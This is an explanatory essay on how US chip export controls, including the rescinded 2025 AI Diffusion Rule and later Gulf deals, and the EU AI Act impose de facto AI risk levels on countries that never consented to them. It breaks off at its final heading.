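# How export controls and market access set AI risk standards for countries that never agreed to them

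## How one state's rule can set the AI risk that others live with

Governments disagree about how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system may become before someone has to restrict it, and no treaty settles the question for frontier AI, the most capable systems. In practice, a few national rules settle much of it. The United States requires a government licence to sell advanced AI chips to many countries. In 2026 it also moved to control who can rent such chips in data centres abroad, and on one occasion it cut off access to finished AI models. Companies must meet duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act to enter its market. Companies and governments in other countries plan around both sets of rules, although they had no part in writing either.

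An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can leave a country or change hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. It first restricted AI chips on October 7, 2022, on national security grounds, and rewrote the controls a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Market access rules instead set conditions on what may enter a country. Either kind of rule can produce a de facto standard, which people follow in practice although no law or treaty requires them to. An excluded state is one that had no part in making a rule that limits or sets conditions on its access to AI.

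### Risk levels, stated and unstated

A risk level is the amount of danger that a rule effectively allows. Some regulators state it as a number. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as low enough to need little further attention. To apply such a figure, a safety engineer combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, once without precautions (the inherent risk) and once with them (the residual risk), and compares the result with it.

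Frontier AI mostly lacks criteria of this sort. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers tend to use capability thresholds instead, which call for particular safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of a dangerous capability. Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the extra danger compared with a baseline, but they pick different baselines, so two firms can both report a small marginal risk and mean quite different things.

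*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a threshold still contains an implicit risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives an example from one developer's safety policy. The developer set its cyber threshold at a model that helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", but it never put a figure on "severe". The assessors gave the developer a score of 4% for how it set its risk tolerance. They wanted a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk, sensibly reasoning that the company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it writes one down.

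A law can also set a risk level without stating it. It needs a threshold for what is dangerous enough to control, a condition that sellers or buyers must meet, and an official who decides whether they have met it. In the US chip controls, the threshold is a chip's computing speed, the condition is a licence for listed destinations, and the official works at BIS. BIS does not have to publish an estimate of how likely a buyer is to use the chips to help build a weapon. Yet a chip just under the threshold can go to most buyers without a licence, while a chip above it goes only where an official finds the danger acceptable. Together, these rules and decisions set a risk level, though it would be hard to express as a number.

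The effects of such a rule also fall unevenly. A licensing officer in Washington weighs danger to American security and foreign policy. A university abroad that cannot get chips is still exposed to the risks of models that American companies train at home, where no export licence applies. A stricter rule can even raise the danger for some people while lowering it for others, for instance if a country cannot get the AI tools it would use to find holes in its own software. The danger that a fixed hardware limit allows can also grow without anyone deciding that it should, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same chips.

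### How regulators count computing power

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 990 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it performs half as many steps, but the bit length doubles, so the score is the same. In its October 2023 rule, BIS set the main licensing threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score, and set a lower threshold for chips with high performance for their area.

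A shipment's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP, so a thousand H100s total about 15.8 million. BIS requires an applicant to state this total and attach a purchase order, and it generally licenses no more than the quantity on that order. Market analysts use a similar measure, the H100-equivalent, which divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Both measures describe theoretical peak performance, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, cautions that a chip's usefulness depends on the work it does.

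Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It equals the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the developer manages to use, times the training time in seconds. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of their peak speed, perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and pass 10^25 in about 29 days. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and such models carry extra safety duties.

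A government can apply a limit on a chip's total processing performance (TPP) before anyone trains a model, but it can apply a training-compute limit only to a model or a plan to train one. Officials use these numbers, though neither measures harm, because a seller can look up a chip's specification and a developer can add up a model's training operations, while there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

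### Chips, rented computing power and market entry

A state that wants to extend its risk level to other countries must control something they cannot easily do without. For AI, there are three such things: chips, rented computing power, and access to a large market.

American firms design nearly all the AI chips. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives these shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. The shares for the firms below Nvidia are calculated from the unit counts.

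| Designer | Home country | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | United States | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | United States | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | United States | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | China | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The ranking covers only these five designers. Epoch AI, which tracks the same five, judges that they account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, so a fuller count would probably lower the American total of 97% only slightly.

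Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the American-designed chips, mostly in Taiwan. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Because the United States designs the chips but does not make most of them, American lawyers had to find a way to regulate goods that never enter the country.

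Ownership of AI computing power is nearly as concentrated as design. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, though its data do not capture every owner. Even leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these large cloud companies for computing power, according to Epoch AI. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG, puts the United States' share of frontier AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15%, the European Union's at less than 5% and everyone else's at 5%, based on estimates from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve.

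Most organisations that need such computing power rent it. Customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a combined 61%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had 4%, the same as Oracle, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). These shares cover all cloud revenue, about a third of which comes from AI services.

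Building a data centre at home does not necessarily free a country from another state's rules, because a foreign company may run it. The surveys for *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* list cloud regions (clusters of data centres) that at least two of the three big American cloud companies have opened or announced in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, India and South Korea. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched 193 countries and found 775 data centre projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of investment was 56%. American operators accounted for all the recorded investment in 26 countries, and Chinese operators did in 8.

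The 48% figure is uncertain because Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, used planned as well as completed investment as a proxy for computing power, and could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value. The legal argument is stronger. A state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. A data centre in Jakarta run by an American firm therefore falls under Indonesian law by the territorial principle and can fall under American law by the nationality principle. Richardson and colleagues stress that which government prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states.

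Many countries have little to bargain with. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a global census of AI chips in public clouds that sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has enough capacity to develop AI, the "Compute South" has chips that mostly run existing models, and the "Compute Desert" has no significant number of chips.

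The European Union holds less than 5% of frontier computing power and designs none of the leading chips. Its influence comes from its market of about 450 million comparatively rich consumers. A company that wants to sell to them has to meet European conditions, no matter where it built its product.

### How an American licence follows a chip abroad

American law can require a licence for a sale between two foreign companies, even if the product has never been in the United States. For example, a Malaysian data centre company that buys a chip that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan may need an American licence to resell it to a Chinese firm.

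BIS regulates exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the end user or end use within one foreign country, as when a company in Kuala Lumpur passes its chips to another company there. BIS (2025) applied the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to all three, for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:5 covers arms-embargoed destinations, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. D:1 covers countries of national security concern, and D:4 covers countries of missile technology concern. D:4 includes Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with which the United States is on good terms.

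Washington has a say over chips made in a Taiwanese factory because of the foreign direct product rule, which BIS sets out in *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. A foreign-made item comes under the US export regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a direct product. Leading chip factories use American machines and design software, so their output can qualify even when the designer, manufacturer and buyer are all foreign.

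A seller whose item comes under the regulations must still check its classification, destination, end use and end user to find out whether it needs a licence and whether an exception applies. BIS has written several of these rules, and its table sorts them by the American input, the foreign product, and the destination or buyer that triggers the control. Some also depend on what the seller knows about where the item will end up.

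BIS has gradually widened the rule. According to a history by the training firm Learn Export Compliance, BIS aimed a version at Huawei, then in 2022 extended that approach to Chinese organisations in advanced computing. On February 24, 2022, less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, it announced versions for Russia and Belarus. It added more in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

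Rules about shipments are harder to apply to rented chips. A customer in another country can log in to an H100 and use it while the chip stays in its rack, so there is no shipment for the rules to cover.

### The Brussels effect

European rules spread in a different way, which Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect. She first argued at length in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU changes conduct outside its borders without using international institutions or asking other nations to cooperate. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* distinguishes this process from political globalisation, in which governments agree on a rule before it applies, and from coercion, in which one government threatens sanctions.

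In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview with a law journal, Bradford (2021) lists five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction has to meet.

1. It has a large and fairly homogeneous consumer market, which companies cannot afford to leave.
2. It has the regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with enough skill and power to turn market size into rules that bite.
3. Its politicians want strict rules. On Bradford's reading the United States had the market and the institutions but from the early 1990s lacked this will.
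4. The rules aim at targets that cannot move. Investors can take their capital to another financial centre, whereas consumers stay where they live.
5. The product or conduct is non-divisible, so that a company gains by following one standard everywhere and loses by splitting its output by market.

The fifth condition, that a product is hard to split between markets, explains why some European rules spread worldwide and others do not. Bradford finds several reasons a product can be hard to split. The reason may be legal, as with mergers, where the strictest authority decides because two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another. It may be technical, as with privacy protections that engineers build into a service from the start. Often it is cost, because one production line is cheaper than two. Where a company can split a product cheaply, it will tend to follow the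 strict rule in Europe and a looser one elsewhere, so the European rule does not spread. AI models could follow either pattern. One set of weights (the numbers that training produces) can serve every country, but a provider can also easily block a feature for users in one region.

Bradford distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules worldwide for their own commercial reasons, without any foreign government changing its law. In the de jure form, foreign governments adopt rules modelled on the EU's. Sometimes local companies that already comply lobby for this so that their competitors bear the same cost. Other times a government with few regulators finds it easier to adopt a detailed text that already exists in several languages.

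### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe a more coercive kind of power. They argue that money, data and goods tend to flow through a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections and because one large intermediary is cheaper to use than many small ones. Businesses build these hubs for profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others, either by watching what passes through (the panopticon effect) or by shutting others out (the chokepoint effect).

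A state with authority over the hub also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman test this on two cases. In financial messaging, where banks depend on the SWIFT system, the United States and its allies could gather information and cut off other countries, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it had no institutions for demanding that other states be disconnected.

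The American AI controls fit this account well. Chip design is the hub, and a licence refusal works as a chokepoint. Know-your-customer checks, which require sellers and data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns them, work as a panopticon. Through the foreign direct product rule, Washington also claims authority over factories in other countries, which it did not do in the SWIFT case. This reduces its need for those countries to agree, but it still has reason to want help from Taiwan and other allies because enforcement abroad is difficult without it.

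Farrell and Newman distinguish their idea from market power, the ability of a state with a large economy to trade on access to it. The AI Act is an example of market power. Bradford calls that power peaceful and quiet, and insists that the EU need not coerce anyone. Critics dispute this, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counts market access conditions among the EU's "coercive means" in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about what a company or country can do if it refuses to comply. A developer that gives up Europe keeps its other customers, while a data centre that loses American chips has about 3% of the market left to buy from, on the shipment figures for late 2025.

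### What state consent means

In international law, a state takes on an obligation by accepting it, usually by ratifying a treaty, or through a custom to which it did not persistently object. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. The US licence requirement and the AI Act do not conflict with this on their face, because they place legal duties on companies, not on Malaysia or Brazil. Washington or Brussels claims authority over companies that are its nationals, sell on its territory or use its technology. How far that authority extends is contested, especially for foreign companies that only use American technology. Whether the excluded states should still have a say is a question of legitimacy, the right to make rules that others have reason to accept, as distinct from the power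 to enforce them.

No treaty fixes a risk level for frontier AI. Bradford argues that treaties on standards are generally hard to get because states must agree that a common standard is worth having, and nobody can guarantee that they will then implement it. AI risk is also hard to measure. If developers cannot agree on a baseline for marginal risk, negotiators have no figure to put in the text. The leading AI states would also have to accept a limit on an advantage that, for now, they can share or withhold as they choose. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty that requires its parties to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, it contains no capability or computing threshold, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security.

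## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and the chip deals that followed

On January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Until then, American controls on AI chips had covered China, other arms-embargoed states and a few dozen more countries. The new rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere, and sorted countries into three groups that determined how easily a buyer could get a licence or avoid needing one. It also capped the computing power allowed to each country in the largest group.

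The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, so the caps never applied to any country. They are still worth examining because BIS had translated a concern about dangerous AI into specific amounts of hardware for each country.

### The dangers BIS named

BIS gave its reasons in the rule's preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces. It cited an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could support military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences that could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice for developing a weapon. The Department of Homeland Security had reached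 a similar conclusion in April 2024. BIS summarised these assessments without giving a probability for any of the harms.

BIS also expected large benefits for health, education and food supply if the models were "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". So the rule was meant to spread American technology as well as restrict it. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) summarised the offer as access to the most advanced American models and chips for buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures.

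BIS gave a further motive in the rule's preamble by quoting a passage from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which it acts, that treats American technological leadership as part of national security. On this reading, a foreign AI industry that overtook the American one would be a security problem even if nobody in it intended harm. This makes the rule's risk level harder to interpret, since a limit on a country's chips could reflect fear of misuse, fear of competition or both.

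### Three groups of countries

The rule's text, reproduced from the Federal Register in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), favours the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company could receive chips without a licence if it and its ultimate parent were both in this group. It first had to certify that, unless BIS agreed, it would not pass the chips to companies outside the group or rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models.

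The barred group was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of these, including China, Russia, Haiti and Zimbabwe. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to their applications. The bar depended on ownership as well as location, so a Chinese company's data centre in Ireland would have faced the same presumption as one in Shanghai.

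Every other country fell into the middle group, which had more than a hundred members. They included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 17 of the EU's 27 member states, such as Poland, Portugal and Austria. BIS would presume that it should approve sales to these countries until they reached a national cap, and would then refuse further sales.

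A company's headquarters could matter as much as the location of its chips. A Polish company that built a data centre in Germany would have needed a licence for chips that a German company could have received there without one.

### The caps in H100s

BIS set the national cap at 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap allowed:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

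The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the rule, gives the same figure of 50,000 advanced chips per country. The cap was a total for the whole three-year period, and chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards it. Because BIS measured the cap in computing power, a country that bought newer, faster chips would have reached it with fewer of them.

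A government could double its country's cap by giving Washington assurances. According to the fact sheet, these arrangements would align the country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given these assurances was empty.

Small buyers could get chips without a licence. A buyer and the rest of its corporate group could together receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, if the buyer certified that they had not already used up the allowance. Sellers had to tell BIS before shipping any order of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. These small orders did not count towards the national cap, which covered only licensed chips.

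The table converts the main limits in the same way and rounds the results.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after assurances to Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

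A middle-group country's cap for three years came to less than 2% of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

### Validated data centres and their conditions

The last two rows of the table cover the part of the rule that would probably have mattered most. Companies could apply to BIS to become validated end users, which let them receive chips without a licence for each sale. Their chips did not count against the host country's cap (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). A country could therefore have far more than 50,000 H100s if most of them went to companies BIS had approved.

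Companies from the favoured group, which include all the big American cloud providers, could apply once for authorisation covering data centres in any country outside the barred group. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within the favoured group, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in Indonesia, more than Indonesia's national cap.

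Any other company could apply for approval one country at a time, unless its parent was in a barred country. An approved company's allowance grew each quarter to the levels in the table. A company based in the middle group also needed its government to have an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could withdraw the approval if either government ended the arrangement.

In return, the owner of the chips had to meet a long list of conditions. Many of them concerned theft and smuggling:

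- The data centre had to meet the US government's security standard for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud services, FedRAMP High, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response.
- Anyone with unescorted access had to pass vetting, which excluded people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a barred country.
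- The owner had to account to BIS twice a year for its chips, keep records for five years and cooperate with American audits. A company approved for a single country also had to report its customers and explain how it could check that the chips were still there, for example from the time a signal took to reach nearby secure servers.

Other conditions went well beyond security. The company had to follow American restrictions on investment in China as if it were American. It had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced Chinese networking equipment from its supply chain, and report joint ventures with Chinese firms. It also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, arbitrary surveillance or other human rights abuses. A data centre company in Kenya, for example, would have had to follow much of American foreign policy to get more chips than the national cap allowed.

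The rule also limited what the data centres could do. Without BIS's permission, a validated company could not train a model above the rule's threshold for advanced AI outside the favoured group, or rent out chips for such training to a company from outside the group. It could fine-tune such a model using no more than 25% of the original training computation, and it could run finished models for customers without restriction. Countries in the middle group could thus host large-scale use of frontier AI, but BIS reserved the training of frontier models on validated chips for 19 places, including the United States.

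### The control on model weights

BIS also controlled the export of AI models themselves for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. BIS would refuse a licence by default if the end user was headquartered outside the favoured group.

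The control also applied to weights produced outside the United States. A new foreign direct product rule covered any such model made in a data centre with controlled chips, including later fine-tuned versions. A Brazilian company that trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in São Paulo would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Argentina.

BIS exempted weights that a developer had published. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the most capable published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. So when a developer released a stronger open model, the threshold rose, and the rule no longer controlled closed models of about the same ability.

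BIS wrote a marginal risk standard into the rule by controlling only models that went beyond the best openly available one. There is a sensible case for this, because a licence protects nobody from a model that anyone can download. However, the level of danger the rule allowed would have depended on the most permissive developer in the world. If a company had published a model that could help build a weapon, the rule would not have controlled closed models that were equally capable of it.

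### What risk level the rule implied

The formula for training compute gives some idea of what the caps would have allowed. If a middle-group country had put its entire cap of 50,000 H100s into one cluster running at 40% of peak speed, the cluster would have performed 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reached 10^26 operations in about 58 days. With a doubled cap, it would have taken 29 days. A buyer with only one year's small orders, 1,700 H100s, would have needed more than four and a half years.

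The small-order exception therefore kept a single buyer well below the threshold for advanced models, but a country that concentrated the chips allowed under its national cap could have trained a few models of that size. It would still have fallen behind as frontier developers moved on to larger training runs. BIS seems to have been willing to accept a limited number of advanced models in Brazil or Poland, so long as it controlled where the weights went and kept the largest projects in countries it trusted.

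The United States government chose this level alone. BIS wrote the rule and planned to review the caps for later years with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before public comment. Foreign governments could comment as any company could, and the Federal Register (2025) lists 67 comments in total. They could formally change their own treatment only by negotiating an arrangement with Washington.

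Like the older chip controls, the rule protected people unevenly. Its cap on Brazil's chips did not make a model from California or Paris any safer for Brazilians. BIS would answer that its legal task is to protect American security and foreign policy, and that other governments can regulate AI on their own territory. That is a fair answer, but few of those governments have any influence over the companies that train the most capable models.

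The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) called the AI Diffusion Rule an attempt to set export and security terms for the world AI market. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The AI Diffusion Framework* observed that export controls once aimed at China and a handful of other countries now determined who could import chips, where they could put them and how they had to secure them.

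### Objections from allies and chipmakers

The European Commission objected to the rule's ranking of EU countries. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the rule would have damaged American relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. He said EU countries should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits, because they cooperate closely with the United States on security and are "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk".

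The division of the EU also fit awkwardly with EU law, under which goods move freely between member states and a company can build in any of them. Under the Diffusion Rule, a German buyer that used the licence exemption had to promise not to pass its chips to a company in Poland without American permission. A Polish data centre would have competed with every other unvalidated buyer in the country for a share of 50,000 H100s, while a Dutch one had no national limit.

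Regnier's argument is stronger on trust than on smuggling. A close ally can still be an easy place from which to resell chips if its customs service is small or its companies are hard to trace. Trust and smuggling risk need different evidence, and membership of a list is not a precise measure of either. The favoured group included Ireland but not Poland, a NATO member with a long border with Belarus, Russia's closest ally.

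Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling as many chips as possible. According to ABC News, Nvidia and its competitor AMD argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president Brad Smith told the US Senate that the rule sent 120 nations the message that "they couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule* (2025) lists Oracle among the critics. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) records that other AI companies publicly supported the rule.

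The strength of the warning about China depends on how many chips China could have supplied. Huawei's share of shipments was only about 3%, and Chinese customers wanted its chips as well. Few middle-group countries could have replaced 50,000 H100s with Chinese hardware within the rule's three years. The warning is more convincing over a longer period, since a government that cannot rely on a supplier has a reason to pay for another one. A second supplier would also weaken the American controls, which work only while buyers have no alternative.

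### The end of the rule

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported the department's view that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and undermined American diplomacy. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, gave the news at an investment forum in Riyadh. TechRadar's *White House drops Biden-era export rules aimed at curbing China's chip access* quoted him complaining that the rule restricted the spread of American technology "all over the world".

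The older export controls remained after the US rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Sellers still needed licences for China, for Chinese-owned companies anywhere and for most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Poland and Portugal could again buy chips without a licence, but sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE still required one.

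The press release did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, however, and the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026, aiming to remove parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace it with a simpler framework. It withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

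The Diffusion Rule formally ended on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule that mainly concerns renting AI chips in foreign data centres. In the new rule, BIS noted that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the provisions that were removed: the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the small-order exception and the validated data centre scheme. The guide uses "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights" where the 2025 text has "artificial intelligence model weights". Several American documents from late 2026 also use the new term to mean ordinary AI, not a more powerful kind.

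### Chips for the Gulf

Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported in May 2025 that the Trump administration planned to replace the caps with negotiations over each country's access to chips. The first deals came the same week, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Nvidia agreed to send 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain. The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation.

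Turning these announcements into licences took another six months. Washington first approved exports for American companies in the UAE, including Microsoft and Oracle. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to the Emirati AI company G42 and to Humain. Each could buy computing power equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The GB300's generation of chips is more than twice as fast as the H100, so each company's allowance equalled at least 70,000 H100s. That is more than the 50,000 the 2025 rule would have allowed to be licensed for an entire middle-group country, but less than the 100,000 it would have allowed one validated company in one country at that date.

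Less is known about the conditions. The Commerce Department said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not describe them. People familiar with the wider agreements told Bloomberg that the agreements included terms against diverting technology to American adversaries, but would not give details of the terms for G42 and Humain. Microsoft's Brad Smith called the conditions on his own company's earlier approvals "very strict". G42 had promised to sell its interests in Huawei, and Humain had said publicly that it would not buy Huawei equipment.

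G42 offered a little more detail. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) reports that the approved chips come under a "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance system that G42 developed and that is approved under Commerce Department guidelines. An Emirati company thus helped design the standard it has to meet, which no middle-group country could have done under the Diffusion Rule. But the Diffusion Rule's conditions were public, down to those on server-room windows, and anyone could check that BIS asked the same of a company in Nairobi as of one in Abu Dhabi. Officials have described terms for the Gulf on security, reporting and diversion, but have not mentioned the earlier ban on use for censorship and surveillance.

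Some Americans thought the risk was now too high. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, said after the May announcement that he had raised concerns about G42 the year before and wanted safeguards before any further agreements. Silicon UK reported that others worried Chinese companies could get the chips or use them through Emirati cloud services.

### The UAE's special status

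In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of Country Group D:4, the missile technology group it had shared with Saudi Arabia, and into A:5, which is mostly for close allies. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitments to protect American technology. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (Mondaq, 2026), chip access under the 2025 framework also depends on the UAE's promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

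Even so, BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips and exempted only a list of approved buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names them: Emirati government agencies, eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI) and, for 270 days, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. To stay on the list after that, the two Emirati companies must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS. Other private companies in the UAE can apply through a process that National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls undefined. The November 2026 rule again required licences for the UAE, with an exception for approved buyers.

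The UAE went from a suspect destination to a privileged one in little over a year, but most of the privilege belongs to its government and to American companies. BIS accepts the risk of an OpenAI data centre in Abu Dhabi indefinitely, but that of an Emirati company's data centre in the same city for only nine months. One defence of this policy is that American companies fall under American jurisdiction wherever they operate, so BIS has more ways to punish them. The policy also gives American companies an advantage over local ones that has little to do with how secure a particular building is.

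### Exporting American standards

The Gulf deals covered particular buyers. In July 2025, the White House began a broader scheme with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Its stated aim is for American AI technologies, standards and governance models to be "adopted worldwide". Governments rarely state so openly in official documents that they want their own rules to become other countries' de facto standard.

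The Commerce Department launched the resulting American AI Exports Program on October 21, 2025, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The department selects and promotes "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. In a Federal Register notice (2025), it invited comments on the programme until November 28. It later set out to assemble a "menu of priority AI export packages" for allies and partners, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*.

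The programme does not require any country to buy a package. It would affect risk standards through the products themselves. A hospital system or tax office that buys a complete package also gets the American developer's choices about which requests the model refuses and who can inspect its records. Changing those choices later could mean replacing the whole system. This resembles the commercial logic of the Brussels effect, except that a government is deliberately promoting the sale.

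### Whether accepting the conditions amounts to consent

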